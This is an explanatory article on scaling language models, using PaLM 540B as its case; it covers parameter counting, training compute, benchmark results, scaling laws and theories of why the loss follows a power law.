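# Scaling language models by parameter count: PaLM 540B and the evidence since

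## What is a parameter, and what does adding more cost?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and developers usually state a model's size as its parameter count. PaLM (Pathways Language Model), which Google announced in April 2022, has 540 billion parameters. OpenAI's first GPT model had 0.117 billion in June 2018, so the largest models of this type grew roughly 4,600-fold in less than four years. Developers paid for this growth because it kept improving results. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, credited larger size with improving the best results on many language-modelling tasks up to that time. Researchers still dispute how much of the improvement came from the added parameters rather than the text and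 computing power used with them, and whether further scaling leads to general intelligence.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its collection of web pages contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Vocabularies differ between models. According to *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's announcement of the model (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), PaLM's vocabulary keeps every space, which matters for computer code, and gives each digit its own token, so the number 540 takes three tokens.

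PaLM and the GPT models are transformers, the most widely used network design for language. A transformer's parameters are the entries of its look-up table and its matrices. The table replaces each token with a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Each matrix turns one list into another, and each of its entries is a multiplier that sets how strongly a number in the first list affects a number in the second. After the look-up, the list passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part multiplies the list by three matrices, and the products determine how much information flows in from each earlier token. A fourth matrix maps the resulting mixture back into the list. The feed-forward part handles each token separately, using one matrix to expand the list, normally to four times its length, and another to shrink it again. After the last layer, the model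 computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

Training uses the loss to measure how wrong the model's probabilities are. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.08 to "that". The loss is 0.82 nats if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token.

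A reported loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 0.135. Cutting the loss by 0.1 nats multiplies that probability by about 1.1, whatever the starting loss.

The training program works backwards through the network to compute how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers.

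### Pre-training, post-training and prompting

Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, is next-token prediction on a huge body of text. Post-training is the training that follows. In instruction tuning, developers continue next-token prediction on instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, they train the model towards whichever of two possible continuations people have marked as better. They may also train it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Post-training changes the values of the parameters but ordinarily not their number, which is one reason two models of the same size can behave very differently.

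A user can also get a model to do a new task without further training. In few-shot prompting, the input contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern while its parameters stay fixed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in the model's 2,048-token input. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

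Few-shot scores should be compared across model sizes with care, because the benefit of the examples also depends on size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues found that adding solved examples to the prompt lowered their smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by about 10%. Jurafsky and Martin add that examples with wrong answers can still help, which suggests that examples mainly convey the task and the form of the answer. A rising few-shot score may therefore reflect better use of the prompt as well as better knowledge of the subject. Google tested PaLM largely with few-shot prompts.

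### Counting the parameters

Kaplan and colleagues give a short formula for the standard transformer. The four attention matrices each have width × width entries, which makes 4 × width². The two feed-forward matrices each have width × 4 × width entries, which makes another 8 × width². Hence, for the whole stack,

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

where N is the number of parameters. The smallest model in the GPT-3 family has 12 layers and a width of 768. Each layer then holds 12 × 768², or about 7.08 million parameters, and twelve layers hold 84.9 million. OpenAI's published figure is 125 million. The missing 40 million sit in the look-up tables: 50,257 tokens × 768 for the vocabulary, plus 2,048 × 768 for positions in the input.

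For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the formula gives 174 billion parameters, and the embedding tables add only about 0.6 billion. Kaplan and colleagues leave the tables out of N because the trends are cleaner without them, but headline figures generally include them. Leaving them out lowers the count by a third for a very small model and by less than half a percent for GPT-3.

Doubling a model's width quadruples N, because width is squared in the formula, whereas doubling the number of layers only doubles N. A wide, shallow network can therefore have the same N as a narrow, deep one. A single number still describes a model's size reasonably well, because shape has surprisingly little effect on loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288, and its loss was within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

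### What the parameters cost

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. To process one token, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a dense model with N parameters uses 2N FLOPs per token, as *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) explains in its analysis of running PaLM.

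Training adds the backward pass. For each matrix the program must compute how the loss depends on the matrix's entries, so that it can adjust them, and also how the loss depends on the numbers that came into the matrix, so that it can carry the calculation back to the layer before. Each of these computations costs as much as the forward pass did. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online guide by engineers then at Google DeepMind, derives the total from the matrix products: 2N forward and 4N backward, or 6N per training token. With D for the number of training tokens and C for the training compute,

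C ≈ 6ND

Google trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.53 × 10²⁴ for PaLM, roughly eight times the training compute of GPT-3. Google ran the training on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips, processors it designs for machine learning.

The rule is approximate, and published figures differ from its estimates. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues report 5.76 × 10²³, about 14% more. The rule omits the computation used to compare tokens with one another in attention. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, the ratio of this computation to the rest is the input length divided by eight times the model's width. For GPT-3's width and an input of 2,048 tokens, the ratio is about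 2%, and it would reach 100% only at nearly 100,000 tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still applies the rule to recent open models. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it counts only the parameters in use.

Adding parameters also takes more memory. At two bytes each, PaLM's parameters alone take up 1.08 terabytes, which must fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* describes storing each parameter in one byte, which halves the total to 540 gigabytes, and dividing the model over 64 TPU v4 chips, at about 8.4 gigabytes per chip. With this setup, PaLM could process a 64-token message, with 1,920 tokens of earlier conversation as context, and produce a 64-token reply in 1.9 seconds.

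Training needs even more memory, because the backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that saving all of these results would take about 84 terabytes for a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and batches of four million tokens. Developers save some of them and recompute the rest, which uses less memory but requires more operations.

A larger model also takes more compute to run. PaLM needs about 1.1 × 10¹² operations for every token it reads or writes. Training a dense model takes 6ND operations and running it takes 2N per token, so running it has used more compute than training once it has processed more than 3D tokens, or three times as many as it trained on. For PaLM, that is about 2.3 trillion tokens. Adding parameters doesn't change this threshold, because it increases training and running compute in the same proportion.

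### Three meanings of "scale"

Brown and colleagues report that language models grew from about 100 million parameters, in the first GPT model, to 300 million, then 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion. GPT-3 was ten times as large as the largest earlier dense model. The table shows how model sizes changed after that, with compute calculated using the 6ND rule.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
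|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 0.117 | – | – |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 300 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 | 270 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | 780 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

MT-NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on a tenth less text. Developers trained most large models of the period on about 300 billion tokens, a practice that Hoffmann and colleagues trace to Kaplan and colleagues' work and to GPT-3's example. So from 2020 to early 2022, compute grew mostly because parameter counts did, and people could call a model "bigger" without saying which quantity they meant.

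PaLM has only 2% more parameters than MT-NLG, but Google trained it on 2.9 times as much text, which took 2.9 times as much compute. Where PaLM does better than MT-NLG, parameter count can explain very little of the difference.

"Scale" can refer to parameters, training text or compute, and Kaplan and colleagues use the word for all three together. In a dense model only two of them can be chosen freely, because the parameter count N and the amount of text D determine the compute C. An experimenter who adds parameters can keep the text the same and use proportionally more compute, or keep compute the same and train on less text. These two experiments can give different answers about whether more parameters help.

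In practice, training compute has also not been proportional to parameter count. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which *ÜberWeb* converts to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about two-thirds of PaLM's training compute, for a model with one sixty-eighth as many parameters.

Language models also improve through better methods, which none of the three quantities measures. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly methods improved. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement in performance than better methods did. Comparing models from different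 years by parameter count alone therefore doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of compute and methods.

Comparing models within one family avoids much of this problem. Google trained an 8-billion-parameter PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens as the largest one, so the amount of text cannot explain a difference between the two. Compute still can, in a sense, because it rose 68-fold along with the parameter count, from 3.7 × 10²² to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

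## What did PaLM show as it grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters?

Google trained PaLM, a dense transformer, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the 62-billion-parameter model trained on the same 780 billion tokens as the other two, so only model size and compute differed among the three. According to Narang and Chowdhery, the training text came from web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and GitHub code. About 22% of it was in languages other than English, and 5% was code.

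### Training one model across two pods

Google presented PaLM partly as a demonstration of Pathways, its system for running a single computation on thousands of chips. Google trained the largest model on 6,144 chips in two pods, which are large clusters of TPUs with fast direct links between the chips. Within each pod, it divided the model's matrices among chips (model parallelism) and gave different groups of chips different text (data parallelism). Between the pods it used only data parallelism, so each pod held a complete copy of the model and processed its own share of the text. The pods then combined the adjustments to the model that they had computed.

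Earlier projects used fewer chips than PaLM. Google trained GLaM and LaMDA on a single pod of older TPUs each, and DeepMind used up to 4,096 of the older chips for Gopher. Microsoft and Nvidia trained MT-NLG on 2,240 graphics processors with pipeline parallelism, in which different chips hold different layers and may sit idle while they wait for one another.

Narang and Chowdhery report a hardware utilisation of 57.8% for PaLM, the highest at that scale at the time. Utilisation is the number of operations the chips perform per second divided by the number they could perform if they never waited for data from memory or other chips. Hardware utilisation includes every operation, even those that recompute intermediate results to save memory, so it is somewhat higher than the share of the chips' capacity used for the 6ND operations that training itself requires.

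Google's engineers reached this figure partly through the way they divided the work and partly by changing the transformer's layers. In a standard layer, the feed-forward part uses the attention part's output, so it cannot start until attention has finished. In PaLM, both parts take the same input, so the chips can compute them together.

The engineering mattered because the training run was long. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper on improving PaLM with a little further training, puts about half of the 540-billion-parameter model's training at 4.4 million chip-hours. The whole run would therefore have taken roughly 8.8 million chip-hours, or 60 days on 6,144 chips. At half the utilisation, it would have taken four months. High utilisation made it practical to train a model of this size, but it doesn't show whether the extra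 parameters were worth having.

### Scores on general benchmarks

Google tested the largest PaLM on 29 widely used English tasks, including factual questions, sentence completion, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. It had higher few-shot scores than earlier large models on 28 of them. The earlier models included GPT-3, Gopher, MT-NLG and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. In its announcement, Google also highlighted PaLM's work on school mathematics problems, computer programming and explaining jokes.

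PaLM's lead over other models varied considerably by task. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 81.1% without solved examples, compared with 74.9% for Chinchilla. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, it scored 82.3%, only 0.3 points above MT-NLG.

A count of tasks won doesn't show how performance depends on size. For that, the smaller PaLM models are more useful. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced Meta's LLaMA models, list scores for all three sizes on several tests:

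| Test | PaLM 8B (%) | PaLM 62B (%) | PaLM 540B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five solved examples | 25.4 | 53.7 | 69.3 |
| Natural Questions, one solved example | 10.6 | 26.5 | 29.3 |
| RACE, middle school, no examples | 57.9 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| RACE, high school, no examples | 42.3 | 47.5 | 49.1 |

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Random guessing would score about 25%. Natural Questions requires the model to answer factual questions without looking anything up. RACE uses questions from English reading exams for school pupils in China.

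Scores on all four tests rise with model size, but they rise less from 62 to 540 billion parameters than from 8 to 62 billion, even though the later step multiplied the parameter count by slightly more (8.7 against 7.75). The MMLU score rose by 28.3 points and then 15.6, and the Natural Questions score by 15.9 and then 2.8. These results suggest diminishing returns, whereas Google emphasised steady improvement on a different benchmark, BIG-bench, in its announcement.

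### BIG-bench and the average human rater

BIG-bench (Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) is a collection of tasks contributed by many researchers for testing what language models can do. It had more than 150 tasks when Google announced PaLM, and *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) gives a later count of 204. In one task, the model reads a list of turns and steps and decides whether someone following them would end up back at the start. In others, it spots sarcasm, names the shape produced by a series of drawing commands, or guesses a film from emoji.

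Google averaged PaLM's scores over 58 tasks that DeepMind had also given to Gopher and Chinchilla. Narang and Chowdhery describe the rise in this average as log-linear, which means that multiplying the model's size by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters and from 62 to 540 billion multiplies the size by similar factors, so a log-linear curve gives similar gains for both. Narang and Chowdhery took this trend as a sign that improvement from scale had not yet plateaued.

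Steady gains of this kind require more and more compute. If the pattern continued, another gain of the same size would need a model with more than 4 trillion parameters and, on the same amount of text, eight to nine times PaLM's training compute. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

Google also claimed that scale had "unlocked" new capabilities as well as improving old ones. Tay and colleagues chose 21 BIG-bench tasks on this basis. On most of them, PaLM's score changed little between 8 and 62 billion parameters and then rose suddenly at 540 billion, but the set also included some tasks that were still very hard for the largest model. Scores on single tasks can rise suddenly while the average rises smoothly, because different tasks can improve at different model sizes.

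With five solved examples in its prompt, the largest PaLM also scored higher on the 58 tasks than the average of the people who attempted them. This is a modest standard, because the average includes people who know little about a task's subject. Experts can score much higher. On MMLU, Hoffmann and colleagues give 34.5% for average raters and 89.8% for experts, so PaLM's 69.3% is about twice the first figure and about 20 points below the second.

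A model that beats people on average can still lose to them on many individual tasks. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning*, the best models had outperformed the average rater on 65% of BIG-bench tasks. Researchers later gathered 23 of the remaining tasks into a subset called BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), which studied prompting on this subset, notes that GPT-3 and PaLM both scored below the average rater on these tasks when asked for the answer directly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* found that even the largest PaLM did no better than chance on dozens of other BIG-bench tasks.

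Some BIG-bench scores may also overstate the skill they are meant to measure. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard, points out that in the shape-naming task the answer is "triangle" whenever the drawing commands contain exactly three lines, so a model can get these questions right by counting commands without working out the shape. The paper also found that many of the problems need only a few steps of reasoning, because their writers had aimed them at the models of the time. Even so, PaLM scored only 44.0% on the shape task.

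### Separating parameters from compute

The results suggest that when the amount of training text stays fixed, a model with more parameters, and proportionally more training compute, usually scores higher.

The PaLM comparison can't separate the effect of parameters from the effect of compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 2.90 × 10²³ FLOP for the middle model, which means that compute rose 7.75-fold and then 8.7-fold, just as the parameter count did. A graph of scores against compute therefore has the same shape as a graph of scores against parameters. Testing whether a larger model makes better use of a given amount of compute would require two sizes trained with equal compute, and no two of the finished PaLM models were trained that way.

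Tay and colleagues tested an unfinished version of PaLM 540B after 182 billion tokens, when its training had used about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, twice as much as the entire training of the 62-billion-parameter model. Both models have scores on nine tests, excluding WinoGrande, whose figures Tay and colleagues seem to have swapped with those of a similar test. The smaller, finished model was ahead on eight of the nine, though by less than one point on four of them. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, it scored 52.5% and the larger model scored 48.0%. After 780 billion tokens, the larger model was ahead on all nine.

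So the 540-billion-parameter model needed much more training before its size gave it an advantage, which fits the later criticism that Google trained it on too little text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger model, though. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters as training goes on, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a model tested partway through such a schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point. A 540-billion-parameter model planned from the start for 182 billion tokens of training might have matched or passed the smaller one.

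Google also trained the 62-billion-parameter model for longer. Touvron and colleagues report that its MMLU score rose from 55.1% to 62.8%, though they give the original score as 53.7% elsewhere. The longer training closed more than half of the MMLU gap to the largest model. It helped less on other tests. Scores on PIQA and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, rose by 0.9 points each. The WinoGrande score stayed the same, and the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell by 0.9 points.

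### Three points and a curve

Three sizes are also very few for fitting a curve. Two points are enough to fix a straight line, so the third provides the only check on whether the trend is straight. A curve that bends gently towards a plateau could pass close to the same three points. Google also trained no PaLM between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so if a task's score was much higher at 540 billion, the rise might have come at 100 billion, at 500 billion, or gradually. MMLU has the same problem between 8 billion parameters, where the model scored at chance, and 62 billion, where it scored over 50%.

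The three models also don't show how much scores vary by chance. Two training runs with the same design can end with slightly different scores, and measuring this variation would take several models of each size, which is hardly practical at 540 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues based their analysis on more than 400 models, which reveal much more about the shape of the curve than PaLM's three, but the largest had only about 16 billion parameters.

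### Comparisons with other developers' models

GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla add more points to the graph, but they differ from PaLM in training text, compute and design details. PaLM scores 69.3% on MMLU, 1.8 points above Chinchilla's 67.5%, with 7.7 times as many parameters and, by Tay and colleagues' figures, 4.3 times as much training compute.

PaLM's small lead on MMLU is also uneven across subjects. In the breakdown by Touvron and colleagues, PaLM scored 77.0% in the humanities and Chinchilla 63.6%. The two were close in the social sciences (81.0% and 79.3%) and in science and mathematics (55.6% and 54.9%), and Chinchilla led in the remaining subjects, with 73.9% to PaLM's 69.6%. A lead that came from size alone would be expected to be more even, so differences in the training text probably played a part. Touvron and colleagues similarly suggest that their own model scored lower on MMLU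 because they trained it on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were trained on up to 2 terabytes of books.

PaLM's middle size gives further evidence that factors other than parameter count matter. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, scored close to chance. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on all 14, with fewer parameters and less training compute than either model. The paper suggests that PaLM's training text may have been better, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or that giving each digit its own token may have helped. Nobody had tested these explanations separately, because that would have meant retraining a large model for each one.

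Differences in testing add to the uncertainty. On the high-school part of RACE, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and the largest PaLM 49.1%, a gap far too large to reflect a real difference in reading ability. Chinchilla's prompts included a few examples, while PaLM's included none. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that they formatted the RACE questions differently from the GPT-3 team, so they don't consider GPT-3's 46.8% comparable with their own result.

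## How much does the training loss fall as parameters are added, and why?

PaLM's three sizes are too few to establish how performance changes with size. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had studied this relationship with many much smaller models, measuring loss instead of test scores. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embedding tables, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. In some runs they held the parameter count fixed and changed only the model's shape.

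### The 2020 sweep

To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter has to make sure that too little text or training time doesn't hold the models back. Kaplan and colleagues ran most of the training for 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in all. A model trained on their full collection of web pages therefore read it about six times, and had almost stopped improving by the end. Under these conditions the loss followed a simple formula:

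L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

L is the loss on held-out web text, in nats per token. N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding tables. Nc is a fitted constant of about 88 trillion, the value of N at which the formula gives a loss of 1 nat. Its value depends on the vocabulary, so it has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.076, determines how quickly the loss falls as N grows.

This formula is a power law, meaning that the loss varies as a fixed power of N. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000, times as many parameters. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.99 nats for one with 10 billion.

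These differences are much larger than the random variation between runs. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that doubling a 1-billion-parameter model lowers the loss by about 0.12 nats, while runs that differ only in their random starting values vary by about 0.02. The trend also held on books and Wikipedia articles, although the models had trained only on web pages. Models with 2 to 207 layers followed the same trend, except those with extreme shapes. The type of network mattered more than its shape, since LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

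By this formula, growing from 8 to 540 billion parameters would cut the loss by 27%. That is a long extrapolation, since PaLM 540B is 360 times as large as the biggest model in the sweep. The formula also assumes plentiful training text.

### The argument from small exponents

In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) argue that returns this small make continued growth unsustainable. They compare language models with numerical methods for solving equations. A typical grid method has an error exponent of 2, so halving the error takes only 1.4 times as many grid points. Random sampling has an exponent of 1/2, which specialists already regard as poor, and needs four times as many samples. Language models have exponents of roughly 0.05 to 0.10. At 0.10, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources, with a matching rise in energy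 use.

Halving the loss may be impossible, even though the arithmetic is right. A text can reasonably continue in many ways, and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The loss therefore has a floor above zero, which the pure power law leaves out. Kaplan and colleagues recognised that their trend had to level off, and guessed that this might happen at around a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, with the parameter count uncertain by about a factor of ten.

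The exponent depends heavily on whether the fitted formula includes a floor, meaning loss that remains however many parameters are added. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted DeepMind's published Chinchilla results and obtained a floor of 1.82 nats and an exponent of 0.35 for the part of the loss that depends on parameter count. With unlimited text, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters would reduce that part by 55%, from 0.36 to 0.16 nats, but would reduce the total loss by only 9%.

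Succi and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that once the floor makes up most of the loss, the total falls slowly whatever the exponent of the remainder, and that large models are well into that range. The refit supports this, since the floor exceeds the part of the loss that depends on N in any model with more than about 9 million parameters. But the total would also fall slowly if a model were already close to the best possible prediction, so a slow fall doesn't show that resources are being wasted. Kaplan and colleagues had imagined adding random tokens to every passage. Every model's loss would rise by the same amount and the percentage gains from size would shrink, but no model would be worse at predicting real text.

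Returns diminish even with the floor included. In the refit, halving the reducible loss takes 7.4 times as many parameters and 6.6 times as much text, or about 49 times the compute. Further scaling may still be useful despite these small exponents, because small reductions in loss can matter. Reducing the loss by 0.1 nats per token over a 100-token passage multiplies the passage's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Scores on particular tasks can also change a great deal while the average loss changes little.

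### Approximating a smooth function more finely

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the loss should follow a power law. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed a geometric explanation in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Complex data often vary in only a few independent ways. For example, a picture of a face has thousands of pixels, but the angle, the lighting and a limited number of facial features account for much of the difference between pictures. The possible pictures then form a surface of fairly low dimension, called a manifold, inside the much larger space of all pixel patterns.

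Suppose a model has to learn a smooth function of d such quantities. It could divide their range into N small cubes and fit a flat piece to the function in each:

- The side of each cube is proportional to N^(−1/d).
- The error of a flat piece grows with the square of the side.
- The loss above the floor grows with the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

With more dimensions, each improvement takes more cubes. Halving the side of the cubes takes four times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. An exponent below 0.1 would then mean that the data have more than 40 dimensions.

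Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial problems, in which "student" networks learned to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. Four divided by the exponent came close to the dimension, d, that they measured inside the students. The match was worse for language, where an exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The theory allows the exponent to exceed 4/d if the function has a simple structure, so this result doesn't refute it, but the exponent for language remains unexplained. The measurement is also uncertain, because the method becomes less reliable above about 20 dimensions and gave only about 7 within a single passage.

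The choice of exponent also makes the comparison harder. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) attributes Kaplan and colleagues' low exponent to training large models on too little text. It derives a dimension of about 5.7 from the Chinchilla results, using a related formula with 2 in place of 4. Sharma and Kaplan's formula would give about 11 for an exponent of 0.35. Barkeshli and colleagues have a more basic doubt, because text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious manifold.

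### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suggest that a model learns indivisible facts and skills, which they call quanta, starting with the most frequently used. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice as large holds twice as many, but the additional ones come up less often in text and so reduce the loss less.

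To get a power law, they assume that the item ranked k in the list is used with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). The loss above the floor is then proportional to the combined frequency of the items the model hasn't learned, which falls as N^(−α).

They showed that this can happen using an artificial task made up of 500 small puzzles. Each puzzle asked whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, and some puzzles came up far more often than others. As the networks grew, they learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly in order starting with the most frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

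The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 using Pythia, a family of openly available models trained on about 300 billion tokens. Given that exponent, their theory predicts that skill frequencies fall with rank at a slope of −1.083. To estimate the real slope, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose predictions seemed to depend on the same parameters. One group involved continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes gave a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

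That is compatible with the theory, but also with many other values. Barkeshli and colleagues found that fitting the same Pythia losses with a floor nearly doubles the exponent. This would move the predicted slope to about −1.16, which is also within the margin. Some tokens became predictable suddenly at one model size, but predictions of most improved over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because most predictions draw on many skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

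Frequency may also not determine the order in which models learn skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If skills depend on one another in this way, a model might have to learn a rarer skill before a more common one.

### Fitting many features into limited width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, look instead at the list of numbers that represents each token inside a transformer. A model can represent a feature, such as the text being in French, as a direction in the space of these lists. A list of m numbers allows only m directions at right angles to one another. To represent more than m features, a model must let their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Each active feature then slightly disturbs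 the others.

When directions are spread evenly through the space, their average squared overlap is 1/m. If this interference is the main source of error, doubling the width should halve the reducible loss. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small network that compressed long lists of features into m numbers and reconstructed them. When they trained the network to keep only the most common features, the loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred, much as in Michaud and colleagues' theory. When the network kept all the features and let them overlap, the loss was close to inversely proportional to m across a wide range of feature frequencies.

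The researchers then compared the prediction that loss is inversely proportional to width with four families of open language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, reports a measured exponent for width of 0.91 ± 0.04, against a predicted value of 1. The prediction also fits the Chinchilla results. The parameter count N depends on layers times width squared, so it grows with the cube of the width if both increase in the same proportion. The loss then falls as N^(−1/3).

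Superposition therefore comes closer than the other theories to predicting an exponent for language without first measuring one. But width alone can't explain the fall in loss. Kaplan and colleagues' wide 6-layer model did about as well as their much narrower 48-layer one, so the extra layers must have made up for the narrower width. The small network that Liu and colleagues studied has no transformer layers, so it can't show what those layers contribute. According to the review, the measurements on real models concern the final step, where the model scores the vocabulary, and don't establish what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network.

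### Power laws in very simple data

Many theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Word frequencies, for example, follow a power law, with a few words very common and a great many rare. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), the data contain an endless series of ever weaker patterns, so a larger model always has more to learn.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss follows a power law only when the training data contains power-law patterns. They generated a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links, and produced sequences by following randomly chosen links from point to point. Neither the points nor the moves followed a power law in frequency. Small transformers learned to predict the next point, and their loss still fell as a power of the parameter count N, with an exponent of about 1.0. The power law fitted the results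 with about one-seventh the squared error of the best exponential curve.

Frequency-ranked skills therefore can't be the only source of power laws, though they may still matter for language. In further experiments with two-layer transformers, the exponent changed with the structure of the data. It was 0.98 for text generated from the statistics of neighbouring token pairs, 0.55 for text written by a one-layer transformer, and about 0.5 for real web text. Real text gave 0.35 under a more conventional training set-up, so the exponent depends on the training method as well as the language.

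Barkeshli and colleagues also question the usual formula for loss, which adds to the floor one term that shrinks as the parameter count N grows and another that shrinks as the amount of text D grows. On the Chinchilla data, a general-purpose neural network predicted held-out losses with roughly half the formula's squared error. When they fitted each model size separately, the exponent for text mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6, but the formula uses a single value. The floor of 1.82 nats and the exponent of 0.35 come from this formula, so they are useful summaries of one set of experiments but may not hold at other scales.

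### How much can a parameter store?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, also measured directly how much information extra parameters can hold. They trained models on biographies of invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. Because they made up the facts, they could count the information exactly. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a birth city drawn from 200 takes 7.6 bits. All the facts about one person, apart from the name, come to about 47 bits.

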